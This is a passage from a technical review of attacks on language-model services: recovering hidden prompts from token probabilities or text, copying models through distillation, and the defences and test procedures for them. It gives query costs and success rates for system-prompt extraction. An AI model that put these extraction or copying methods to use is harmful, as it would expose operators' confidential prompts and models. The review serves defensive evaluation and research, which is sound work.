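The lower figures for Llama 3 Instruct may reflect Meta's more thorough training in safety and following instructions, as *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* suggests, but they may also reflect a less thorough attack. The Llama 3 inverter trained on 16 steps and read 32, and it made half as many passes through the training data as the Llama 2 inverter. The most comparable figure for Llama 2 Chat is 45.4 per cent, from an inverter with the same step counts.

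### What the attack requires

Training a PILS inverter took about a week on four graphics processors, and storing 16 steps for each of the 2 million prompts took more than 500 gigabytes. The inverter also performs much worse on models other than the one it was trained for. Token F1 measures how many tokens the guess shares with the true prompt, regardless of order, on a scale from 0 to 100. On the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the inverter's token F1 score fell from 84.2 to 47.4. On Mistral 7B, a model from another company, it scored 37.7, while output2prompt scored 61.0.

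All the targets were open models, probably because collecting the training data from a closed model would take too many queries. For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2 million prompts with 16 steps each would require about 147 billion logprobs. Even at four logprobs per query, the rate Carlini and colleagues achieved before OpenAI changed its service, that would take about 37 billion queries.

A service that runs an open model behind a hidden prompt is a more realistic target, because the attacker can train the inverter on their own copy of the model and query the service only about the hidden prompt. For a model of width 4,096, reading 64 steps at the same rate would take about 66,000 queries. If the service returned only text but allowed a logit bias, Carlini and colleagues' best method would need nearly a million queries. Both estimates assume that the attacker can keep the earlier part of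 the reply fixed while changing the bias at each step.

### System prompts

PILS did much worse on system prompts. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* doesn't report exact recovery for them, only token F1 and BLEU, which measure how much the recovered text overlaps with the real prompt. On a public collection of role-playing prompts, PILS had a token F1 of 38.3 and output2prompt had 25.3. On prompts from OpenAI's store of custom chatbots, the scores were 34.1 and 32.2, too close to show a real difference with so few test prompts.

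Training the inverter further on 50 prompts from each collection raised PILS's token F1 scores to 50.7 and 43.7. Its BLEU score on the store prompts was still only 16.4, compared with 79.4 on the held-out prompts in the main test. The guesses therefore contained many of the right words but few of the original sentences.

One likely reason is that chat models learn not to reveal their instructions. System prompts also tend to be longer than ordinary requests and cover several matters at once, such as the model's role, tone and knowledge. The attack was also quite limited, because PILS used the reply to a single question, "Who are you?", while output2prompt used 64 sentences drawn from four questions.

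### What the text alone gives away

*Language Model Inversion* concludes that a service can fully protect its prompts by returning only text and setting the temperature to zero. In its experiments, an inverter trained on text recovered no prompts exactly. Output2prompt's later results show that an attacker could do more with text than this inverter did.

*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) improves on output2prompt by using the target model as part of the inverter. A trained encoder turns a reply into internal vectors, which the target takes in place of its usual input and uses to generate a guess at the prompt. Because the target already encodes much of the relationship between prompts and replies that the inverter would otherwise have to learn, the method matched output2prompt with 20 to 30 per cent of the training data.

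The attacker needs the target's weights, which limits the method to open models. Across eight collections of user prompts, the method recovered 10.4 per cent of prompts exactly from one reply each, compared with 4.0 per cent for output2prompt. Output2prompt scored lower here than in the PILS comparison, which shows how much these figures depend on the choice of prompts and training data.

Ye and colleagues recovered only two of 500 system prompts exactly. But when they used GPT-4o instead of people to judge the guesses, their method scored 94.2 out of 100, against 79.2 for output2prompt. Such guesses may be all a competitor needs to imitate a chatbot, though they wouldn't be enough to recover a password in the prompt. Real system prompts may be harder to recover, because GPT-3.5 wrote the ones in this test from short descriptions of chatbots.

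An attacker can also train an inverter without weights, probabilities or a large collection of prompts. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) has the target continue a text from each token in its vocabulary, reverses the order of the tokens, and trains a new model to predict the next token of the reversed text. The new model learns to write backwards, so when the attacker gives it a reversed reply, it continues with the prompt, also in reverse. One pass through the vocabulary of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba, takes about 38 million tokens, which would cost $38 at $1 per million tokens. A short final training stage uses 400 real prompts.

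On 100 test prompts, this method had a BLEU score of 63.1, compared with 40.6 for output2prompt, but it was slightly worse at capturing the overall meaning. Suhail and colleagues also report an "exact match" score of 64.8. This can't be the percentage of whole prompts recovered, because each perfect match would have a token F1 score of 100, so the average would be at least 64.8, and they report 63.6. Accuracy fell sharply when the replies came from a different model, with a BLEU score of 17 for Llama 2 Chat.

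### Showing fewer probabilities

L2T recovered prompts poorly unless it had almost all of the 32,000 probabilities. PILS shows that a few thousand values can contain as much information as the full list, so L2T's difficulty probably came from how it processed the probabilities. Returning only the top few thousand probabilities may therefore not protect a service's prompts.

*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of a top-k limit with an attack called SODA, which searches for the prompt instead of training an inverter. SODA starts with an equal mixture of all possible tokens at each position in the prompt. It repeatedly adjusts the mixtures to bring the model's output closer to the observed output, and checks whether the top token in each mixture reproduces that output when they are combined into a prompt. The attack requires access to the model's weights.

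The table shows how often SODA exactly recovered random prompts of one to three tokens from a model with 33 million parameters. The columns differ in the length of the reply the attacker saw.

| Logits shown for each reply token | 1 token | 10 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, text only | 0.7% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Top 1 | 1.6% | 26.1% | 69.0% |
| Top 5 | 19.5% | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| Top 100 | 91.8% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
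| All 50,257 | 99.9% | 98.0% | 94.1% |

When the reply was long, revealing only the top logit for each token raised prompt recovery from 16.7 to 69.0 per cent. The text-only results assume a temperature of zero, so they contradict the claim that text generated at that temperature is completely safe.

Logits also let the attacker check a guess. When SODA had only one token of text, 98.2 per cent of the prompts it accepted as matches were wrong, because many different prompts produce the same next token. With ten tokens of text, 48.8 per cent were wrong. When it had the top two logits for just one token, every match in the test was correct.

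These prompts were much shorter than a normal system prompt, and recovery quickly gets harder as prompts get longer. Using all the logits for one reply token, SODA recovered 13.6 per cent of random ten-token prompts from the same model and none from a model with 3 billion parameters. Natural sentences were easier, but the longest one it recovered had 17 tokens. In a test on 5,000 made-up messages of 15 to 24 tokens containing personal details, SODA recovered no whole message and less than 1 per cent of the private tokens, though nine of the private tokens it recovered came from passwords.

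### Temperature and noise

A service can also change the temperature of the probabilities it returns. L2T was most accurate at a temperature of 1 and less accurate at higher or lower temperatures. But an attacker who knows the temperature can reverse the change. In the three-class example from the introduction, a temperature of 2 gives A and B probabilities of 0.506 and 0.307. The logarithm of their ratio is 0.5, and multiplying it by the temperature gives the original gap of 1 between their logits.

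When the service returns only text, a higher temperature makes the model's wording more random, and the attacker can't undo that. But Ye and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 1 to 2 reduced the rate of exact recovery only from 6.95 to 4.55 per cent. Adding noise inside the model's first layer hindered recovery more, but the noise setting they considered a reasonable balance lowered the BLEU score of the model's ordinary replies by about 8 per cent.

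*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* notes that removing logit bias would block PILS, as it does the attacks on the last layer. The PILS experiments used only unaltered logprobs, so they don't show how much rounding or noise a service would need if it kept logit bias.

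## Language-model services that withhold probabilities

The simplest defence against attacks that read token probabilities is to return none. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues listed what the main services returned. OpenAI gave the log probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4, Google did the same for its Gemini models, and Microsoft gave five for the OpenAI models it hosts on Azure. OpenAI returned none for GPT-5, and Anthropic returned none for Claude. The details have since become more complicated, mainly because the newest models reason before they answer.

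### Which models still return logprobs

OpenAI's recent models write hidden reasoning before their answer, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.2*, customers can get logprobs from GPT-5.2 only if they set the effort to "none". Asking for them at any higher setting, or from the original GPT-5, produces an error.

The same rule applies to the newer models covered in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. But the two most capable, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, don't have the "none" setting, so they never return logprobs. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, which implies that they return logprobs with reasoning off, although OpenAI doesn't confirm this.

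Customers have had mixed results when requesting logprobs from OpenAI's models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user tested four models. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives for each token. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of the generated token, but gave a server error when the user requested two or more alternatives. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. A separate post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, describes empty results whenever the customer also requires the answer in a fixed data format. OpenAI's service uses different error messages when it refuses logprobs, so these problems look more like faults than a policy.

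Google introduced logprobs on Vertex AI, its cloud service for developers, in July 2025. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, promoted them as a way to build more reliable applications, and Google Cloud's reference documentation recommends them for analysing a model's confidence. But in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reports that preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro returned logprobs until the service began rejecting the requests. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, got logprobs from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from either model in the title.

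Access to logprobs from the older model has also been unreliable. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, one user reports losing access overnight on one of Google's interfaces, and another says the feature was available only intermittently for almost a year. Google's newer Interactions interface also lacks the settings for requesting logprobs, according to *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

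A mirrored copy of Microsoft's 2025 Azure documentation lists logprobs and logit bias as unavailable with reasoning models. The five logprobs in Liu and colleagues' list therefore presumably come from older models.

| Models | Logprobs |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Probably, with reasoning off |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | With reasoning off |
| GPT-5 | None |
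| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | None, according to users |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, with interruptions |
| Claude | None |
| Reasoning models on Azure | None in 2025 |

Some of the models that do return logprobs will soon be shut down. OpenAI gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4, but it has announced none for the current versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

### Possible reasons for the change

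OpenAI doesn't explain the restriction in either guide. J_Kvt asked Google directly whether the missing Gemini logprobs were a bug or a deliberate decision.

A plausible technical reason for withholding logprobs is that, when a model reasons before answering, they can badly mislead customers who use them as confidence scores. Suppose a model's reasoning about a yes-or-no question leads to "yes" on 70 per cent of attempts and "no" on the rest, and the model then gives whichever answer it reached a probability of 0.99. The answer's logprob would indicate near-certainty every time, even though the model would answer "no" on 30 per cent of attempts.

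Secrecy is another possible reason. Logprobs for the reasoning would reveal text that OpenAI hides, and logprobs for the answer could help someone recover a system prompt or the model's last layer. But protecting the last layer can't have been the main concern with GPT-5.2, because customers can turn reasoning off and get logprobs from what is presumably the same layer. OpenAI also disables the temperature setting when reasoning is on, which fits the technical explanation at least as well as the secrecy one.

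In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a forum user guesses that OpenAI had been altering the logprobs it returned, to hide special tokens and the probabilities of unlikely tokens, and then gave up on the feature. The user offers no evidence.

### Anthropic's report on the copying of Claude

Anyone who wants to copy Claude has to work from the text it produces. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies did this, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with the model. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies got around this through proxy services that resell access.

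| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe wording |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

The totals average only about 700 exchanges per account, so a limit on each account would have had to be quite low to make much difference. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

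Anthropic says it linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure details. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and matched metadata from the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected the MiniMax campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

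All of these claims rest on Anthropic's account. Anthropic says other companies saw the same activity in some cases, but it doesn't name them or publish the metadata that would let outsiders check the attribution. It also has an interest in the conclusions, because it competes with the three companies and uses the report to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

Anthropic doesn't present enough evidence for its claim that the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Sixteen million exchanges could be valuable training data, but Anthropic doesn't measure how much they improved any of the three companies' models. That would require comparing a model trained with Claude's answers to one trained without them, which only the accused companies could easily do.

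### Why text is enough

A language model's reply is a series of hard labels. At each step, the original model outputs one token, and the copier trains a surrogate to give that token a higher probability. If the replies in the 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, they would contain 16 billion such labels.

Random sampling also puts information about the probabilities into the text. Let *p*ᵢ be the original's probability for token *i* and *q*ᵢ the surrogate's. As with a classifier, training on the full probabilities pushes the surrogate's logit for that token in proportion to *p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ. Training on a sampled token *y* pushes it in proportion to 1 − *q*ᵢ if *y* is token *i*, and −*q*ᵢ otherwise. At a temperature of 1, the average push is the same:

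$$p_i(1-q_i) + (1-p_i)(-q_i) = p_i - q_i$$

In the example where the original model gives A a probability of 0.665 and the surrogate starts at one third, sampled text pushes A up by 0.667 in 66.5 per cent of cases and down by 0.333 in the rest. The average is an upward push of 0.332, the same as the push from the full probabilities.

A single sampled token gives a push that varies around the average with a standard deviation of 0.47, and averaging over about 100 tokens reduces this to 0.05. Full probabilities give the average push directly, so a copier would need fewer queries. They would help less at the many steps where one token is almost certain, such as the end of a common phrase. If the surrogate and the original split text into different tokens, the copier first has to convert the probabilities from one vocabulary to the other.

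Text has an advantage over probabilities because it can include an explanation of how the model reached an answer. Anthropic says that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind an answer it had already completed. The answer to a maths problem may be a single token, but a worked solution can give the surrogate several hundred tokens to train on, including the intermediate steps it would need for similar problems.

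Copying a narrower skill takes much less text. In *JUDGESTEALER*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) copied the ability of models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge the quality of other models' answers, using budgets of about 300 and 2,000 queries. The researchers asked for a score for each answer and derived comparisons from the scores, so that scores of 8, 6 and 5 gave three pairwise comparisons and a ranking with no extra queries. These comparisons agreed with direct ones about 89 per cent of the time.

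The highest accuracy among the copies of the judges was 73.3 per cent for scoring answers, 87.0 per cent for choosing the better of two and 71.6 per cent for ranking a list. Sun and colleagues also smoothed the scores during training, which made the copy treat neighbouring scores as related. The attacker thus supplied some of the information about close alternatives that a soft label would have contained.

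### Altering the text to make it less useful for training

A service that returns only text has to put any distortion into that text. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared three kinds of defence in nine configurations. Paraphrasing rewrites each reply with another model. Poisoning replaces some correct replies with plausible wrong ones. Throttling either removes the reasoning or cuts the reply off after a fixed number of tokens.

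The original model, or teacher, was Qwen3-14B, and the surrogate, or student, was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both open models from Alibaba. Jiang trained the student on the teacher's replies to 10,000 prompts: 3,000 on maths, 3,000 on coding and 4,000 on general requests. The student then took a maths test of 500 problems and a coding test of 164, both scored as the percentage correct, and a conversation test scored from 1 to 10 by another model. The last column shows the harm to customers, measured as the average percentage by which the defence lowered the teacher's own scores on the three tests.

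| Replies the student trained on | Maths | Coding | Conversation | Loss to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | – |
| Paraphrased, lightly | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Paraphrased, moderately | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Paraphrased, heavily | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 5% wrong | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| 15% wrong | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 5.2% |
| 30% wrong | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 9.8% |
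| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| Cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Cut off at 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 1.4% |

Removing the reasoning was the only change that lowered scores much, and it did so only in maths. Jiang suggests that coding scores held up because a program already contains the logic of its solution. Most of the other differences are too small to mean much. On the coding test, for example, a difference of 2.4 percentage points is four problems.

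Jiang concludes that defences of this kind can't broadly prevent copying. That may be right, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it appears, because the table omits the student's score before training. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could already solve maths problems and write code, and it would have kept those abilities even if a defence had stopped it learning anything from the teacher. A score close to 67.8 therefore doesn't show that the student learned from the teacher despite the defence.

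The defence that removes the reasoning is supposed to return the final answer unchanged, yet it lowered the teacher's own maths score from 78.4 to 12.6 per cent. Either the process often lost or damaged the answer, or the test couldn't parse what remained. The student may therefore have done badly partly because many of its training answers were unusable, and not just because they lacked working. A service that removed reasoning without damaging the answers might harm its customers less but also hinder the copier less.

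Jiang's attacker sent each prompt once and trained on every reply. A more careful attacker could run the code or check the maths and discard wrong answers, which would weaken poisoning further. An attacker who received only final answers could train the student to produce its own reasoning, keeping only the attempts that reached the right result.

### Antidistillation sampling

Jiang didn't test methods that change how the model chooses its tokens, such as antidistillation sampling, the source of ADS-C's formula for distorting a classifier's scores. Before choosing each token, a service using this method compares two versions of a small stand-in for the copier's student, as ADS-C does for each class. It then raises the probability of the tokens that the worse version favours.

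Suppose the next token could be A, B or C, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the comparison gives harm values of 0, 2 and 8. If the service multiplies the harm values by 0.1 and adds them to the logits, the probabilities change from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.571, 0.257 and 0.172, so C appears almost twice as often. If A's logit were 10 instead of 2, its probability would fall only from 0.9998 to 0.9997. The method therefore mostly changes tokens where the model gives more than one option a substantial probability, which is why the text can stay readable and the answer is often still right.

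A copier can get around ADS-C by discarding the scores and keeping the labels. This doesn't work against antidistillation sampling, because the distorted choices are in the text itself. Honest customers also get text that the model would otherwise have been less likely to write, and a single bad token in a calculation or a program can spoil the whole answer. A stronger distortion does more harm to both the student and the customer. The service also has to run two versions of the stand-in for every token it writes.

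An adaptive attacker might still remove some of the distortion by checking or paraphrasing the answers. If the harm comes from the choice of words, rewording the answers with another model could undo it while keeping the content.

*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) describes a defence that keeps answers accurate but tries to waste the queries of anyone copying the model. The system scores each session for suspicion using the length of the questions, words such as "explain", and how long the session has lasted. Once the score is high enough, the service adds a sentence to its answers mentioning an obscure topic, such as an abandoned theory of medicine. A program that takes its next questions from previous answers will then follow these topics and learn little of use.

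This reduced the copies' agreement with the original by 6.2 per cent on average. The defence works best against attackers who choose their queries this way, and splitting queries across many sessions delays it. The networks that Anthropic describes, with thousands of accounts each, would be well placed to do that.

Anthropic relies mainly on detection. It looks for large numbers of similar prompts across coordinated accounts, shares its findings with other companies, and has tightened its checks on accounts for education, research and start-ups. It is also developing ways to make Claude's output less useful for copying the model, but gives no details or results.

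### Costs to customers, researchers and auditors

Developers lose an easy way to measure a model's confidence when a service withholds probabilities. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer had used logprobs from GPT-4o and its smaller version to judge answers drawn from a collection of documents, but had to stop when moving to GPT-5 mini.

A customer can instead ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. If the model answers "yes" 80 per cent of the time, estimating that figure to within five percentage points takes about 250 replies, whereas one logprob would be enough for a model that doesn't reason. For a reasoning model, though, repeated questions provide information that the final logprob doesn't. In the example above, they would show that the model answers "yes" only about 70 per cent of the time.

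Rare outputs are a bigger problem for researchers. With logprobs, they can see that a model gives some dangerous or biased answer a probability of one in 1,000. Without them, they would need to sample about 10,000 replies to see that answer ten times. Researchers can study all the logits of an open model, but the results may not apply to a closed model trained differently.

When a service withholds probabilities, auditors also lose their most sensitive test of whether it runs the model it advertises. Kim and Lee's screening for derivatives of a known model requires at least one logprob per token, which GPT-5.2 provides with reasoning off but GPT-6 Astra and Claude don't. The signatures that Finlayson and colleagues proposed require thousands of logits.

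If a company quietly replaces a model and the probability of a certain token falls from 0.665 to 0.645, an auditor with logprobs would see the value change from −0.408 to −0.439, perhaps after averaging a few replies to remove small variations between the company's machines. An auditor who could only count how often the token appeared would need about 4,400 replies for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. Longer replies contain many token choices and would make the test more efficient, but it would still depend on sampling.

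Customers of the proxy services in Anthropic's report may have the most reason to run such a test. They pay an unofficial reseller for access to Claude, and the reseller could save money by answering with a cheaper model. Since Claude returns no logprobs, those customers have to judge from the text alone which model they are using.

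## How to test a model whose output scores are altered

AAA did well in its designers' tests but failed when attackers reversed direction. Research on adversarial examples has a long history of such failures, and the testing rules learned from them also apply to services that alter their scores.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

Most of this history concerns white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's weights. The attacker can use them to calculate exactly how each pixel affects the scores and change the picture accordingly. A defence can spoil this calculation without making the model any harder to fool, because the adversarial examples still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking.

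Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences from one machine learning conference. Seven relied on masking, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training and held up as well as their designers had claimed.

One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the calculated slope is zero. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when getting the model's answer but replaced it with a smooth ramp when calculating the slope. With changes of up to 8 brightness steps, accuracy fell from the reported 50 per cent to zero. When the defence was combined with adversarial training, accuracy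 fell from 80 to 30 per cent, below the 47 per cent that adversarial training achieved alone.

Another defence resized each picture at random and added a random border. Its designers reported 32.8 per cent accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a more thorough one as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to zero by averaging the slopes over many random versions of the picture.

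After this, designers tested their own work more carefully. Almost none tried adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then examined 13 recent defences and got past all of them. They had chosen the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't an estimate of how often defences fail in general. Nearly all of these defences had passed their designers' own adaptive tests, but many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the designers', but no single attack would have worked on all 13.

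Most re-tests since 2025 have also broken the defences. For language models, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one study that bypassed 12 defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads). Another study bypassed all eight injection defences it tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes that withstanding a fixed set of attacks doesn't show that a defence is robust. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that many academic tests still use only attacks that don't adapt to the defence. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), simple adjustments to model inversion attacks recovered substantially more training data despite the defences.

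*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and restore a picture before classifying it. One only masked the gradient, but those that restored realistic detail kept most of their accuracy under adaptive attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), however, finds no defence that combines practical and provable robustness with reasonable overhead.

Masking can also happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found it in classifiers for marks on voting ballots. These models were often so confident that their outputs were exactly 1 and 0, and the calculated slope was zero. The models seemed robust although nobody had added a defence. Rounded confidence scores can mislead a tester in the same way.

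### Why altered scores invite the same mistake

Post-processing defences such as AAA hide the slope from attackers who use the public interface. They leave the labels and the decision boundary unchanged, as Fu and colleagues say of their own defence, so every adversarial example for the original model still works. If a score-based attack fails, the tester learns that this search found no adversarial example, but learns little about how many exist.

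Chen and colleagues showed how much an altered interface can hide by applying AAA to an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and to one with adversarial training. The figures are the percentages of pictures labelled correctly after a Square attack of 2,500 queries.

| Model | Clean scores | Scores altered by AAA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.09 | 80.59 |
| Adversarial training | 67.44 | 80.13 |

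With clean scores, the models are 67 percentage points apart. A tester who saw only the altered scores would rate them as about equal, with the fragile one slightly ahead. (The ordinary model did start from a higher accuracy, so it lost more under attack.)

Part of the reason is that the reported margin no longer measures the attack's progress. Tramèr and colleagues warn against tests in which an attack could find the best possible value of its measure and still not fool the model. AAA's linear formula deliberately creates this situation, so a better search for low margins only leads more reliably to the wrong pictures.

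### A test procedure

The following steps separate what the model resists from what the alteration hides.

1. State what the attacker sees and knows. Athalye and colleagues include the type of output, such as logits or only the top label, among the facts that define a test. They would also have testers assume that the attacker knows at least the model's architecture and training method. For altered scores, testers should also say whether the attacker knows the formula and its settings. Against the Dashed Line Defense, that knowledge is enough to recover the true margin from a single reply.

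2. Test the model without the alteration. This gives the baseline, and it shows how the model would fare if someone stole the weights or the company used the same model in a product that lacked the defence.

3. Attack the defended interface with methods designed for it, and try the same methods on the undefended model. Simulated annealing did the most damage to the Dashed Line Defense, but it is a weak attack even on undefended models, so surviving it is poor evidence for a defence.

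4. Run label-only attacks, and transfer attacks, which try adversarial examples made on another model. An alteration that preserves the labels can't affect either, so they limit how much protection it can give. The same check belongs in privacy tests, since label-only attacks got around MemGuard.

5. Send the same input more than once. If the replies differ, the noise is fresh and an attacker can average it away. If the label itself sometimes changes, an attacker who needs to succeed only once can also keep trying: an attack that works one time in 20 has a 64 per cent chance of working at least once in 20 attempts. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends testing a version without the randomness as well, because the randomness often adds no protection and makes the test harder to interpret.

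6. Report the share of successful attacks at several numbers of queries. Averages can mislead. In tests by Javeri and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the Square attack took 112 queries per success against the undefended model and only 11 against the Gradient Confusion Defense. The defence hadn't made attacks ten times faster. It had cut the success rate by more than two-thirds, and the average counts only the successes, presumably on the pictures that were easiest to fool.

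7. Measure the cost to users, in both accuracy and calibration. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and averages the gaps. AAA reduced this error on ImageNet from 5.42 to 4.30 per cent for one network. But errors within a group can cancel out. If a service reports 0.8 for some answers that deserve 0.95 and for equally many that deserve 0.65, the calibration error is zero. Testers should therefore also count how many answers cross a threshold that customers might use.

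When testers run several attacks, Athalye and colleagues recommend counting a picture as safe only if it survives all of them. Javeri and colleagues instead judge their defence by the more successful of two adaptive attacks, which succeeded on 30.1 and 24.0 per cent of pictures. If the two attacks had no successful picture in common, together they would succeed on about 54 per cent.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs of gradient masking, and several of them work for altered scores:

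- An attacker with less information does better. If a label-only attack beats a score-based one with the same number of queries, the scores are probably misleading the attacker.
- Random changes find adversarial examples that the guided search missed.
- Allowing larger changes to the picture doesn't raise the success rate.
- The attack still fails on some pictures when there is no limit on the changes. With no limit, the attacker could replace the picture with one from another class, so a working attack should always succeed.

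A test that shows any of these signs needs a better attack before anyone relies on its result. Even without them, a test may still be too weak.

### How many repeats reveal a difference in score

Where the noise is fresh, a tester can calculate how many repeats an attacker needs. Suppose two pictures have true scores that differ by δ, and the service adds independent noise with a standard deviation of σ to each reply. If the attacker averages *M* replies for each picture, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

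$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2}{M}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{M}}$$

For the true difference to be at least two standard errors, the attacker needs

$$\delta \ge 2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{M}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M \ge \frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives 8 × 0.01/0.0025 = 32 replies per picture. With 32 replies, the attacker picks the wrong picture about 2 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent with one reply per picture. As in Caliber's bound, the number of replies needed grows with the variance of the noise, so doubling σ quadruples it. Halving the difference δ also quadruples it. The attacker needs 128 replies per picture for a difference of 0.025, and 800 for a difference of 0.01.

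An attacker who keeps the average for the current picture has to send only the new candidate 32 times, so a Square attack that tries 115 changes would take about 3,700 queries. This estimate is cautious because a wrong decision usually wastes a step without ending the attack.

The formula applies only when the noise averages to zero and is independent in every reply. It doesn't apply to AAA or the Gradient Confusion Defense, which distort the score in the same way each time. It also doesn't apply directly to noise that depends only on the input, because a tester would have to average over near-duplicate inputs, whose true scores differ slightly.

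### An invented example

A hypothetical classifier labels 94 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly and alters its scores without changing the labels. Testers attack 1,000 pictures that it labels correctly, with the same small limit on how much each attack can change a picture. The table gives the percentage of these pictures that the classifier mislabels under each attack.

| What the attacker uses | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
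|---|---|---|---|
| Clean scores | 62 | 96 | 99 |
| Altered scores, ordinary attack | 9 | 18 | 19 |
| Altered scores, adapted attack | 11 | 47 | 78 |
| Labels only | 1 | 14 | 81 |
| A similar public model, one query per picture | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| The model's own weights | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If the company announced that its classifier "withstands 82 per cent of attacks", it would be reporting a single cell, the ordinary attack on altered scores with 1,000 queries. An attacker who ignores the scores and has 10,000 queries fools the classifier on 81 per cent of the pictures, so the classifier withstands only 19 per cent of those attacks. An attacker limited to 100 queries would do best with examples made on the public model, an attack that the company's figure leaves out.

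Combining the attacks lowers the figure again. Suppose that for 93 per cent of the pictures, at least one of the four attacks that use the public service succeeds within 10,000 queries. Then only 7 per cent are safe from an attacker who tries all four.

Attackers who have the weights fool the classifier every time, but reporting only that result could also mislead readers. For attackers who use scores and have 1,000 queries, the alteration reduces the success rate from 96 per cent to 47 per cent, even when they adapt.

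None of these figures measures how altered scores affect customers. Suppose a customer sends every answer with a confidence below 0.9 to a human reviewer, and altering the scores raises the share of answers sent to review from 8 per cent to 22 per cent. The customer's reviewers then have nearly three times as much work, even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

### What outside testers need to see

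Outside testers often have the same access as customers. Labels are enough for them to measure accuracy and to run label-only and transfer attacks. Several other measurements become unreliable when the scores are altered:

| Measurement | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Calibration | It describes the altered scores, which matter to customers, and not the model's own |
| Distance from the decision boundary | The reported margin may rise as the true margin falls |
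| Score-based attacks | A failure may be due to the model or to the alteration |
| Membership inference from scores | A low success rate may disappear if someone obtains clean scores |
| Comparison of two versions | A new setting in the defence can look like a change in the model |

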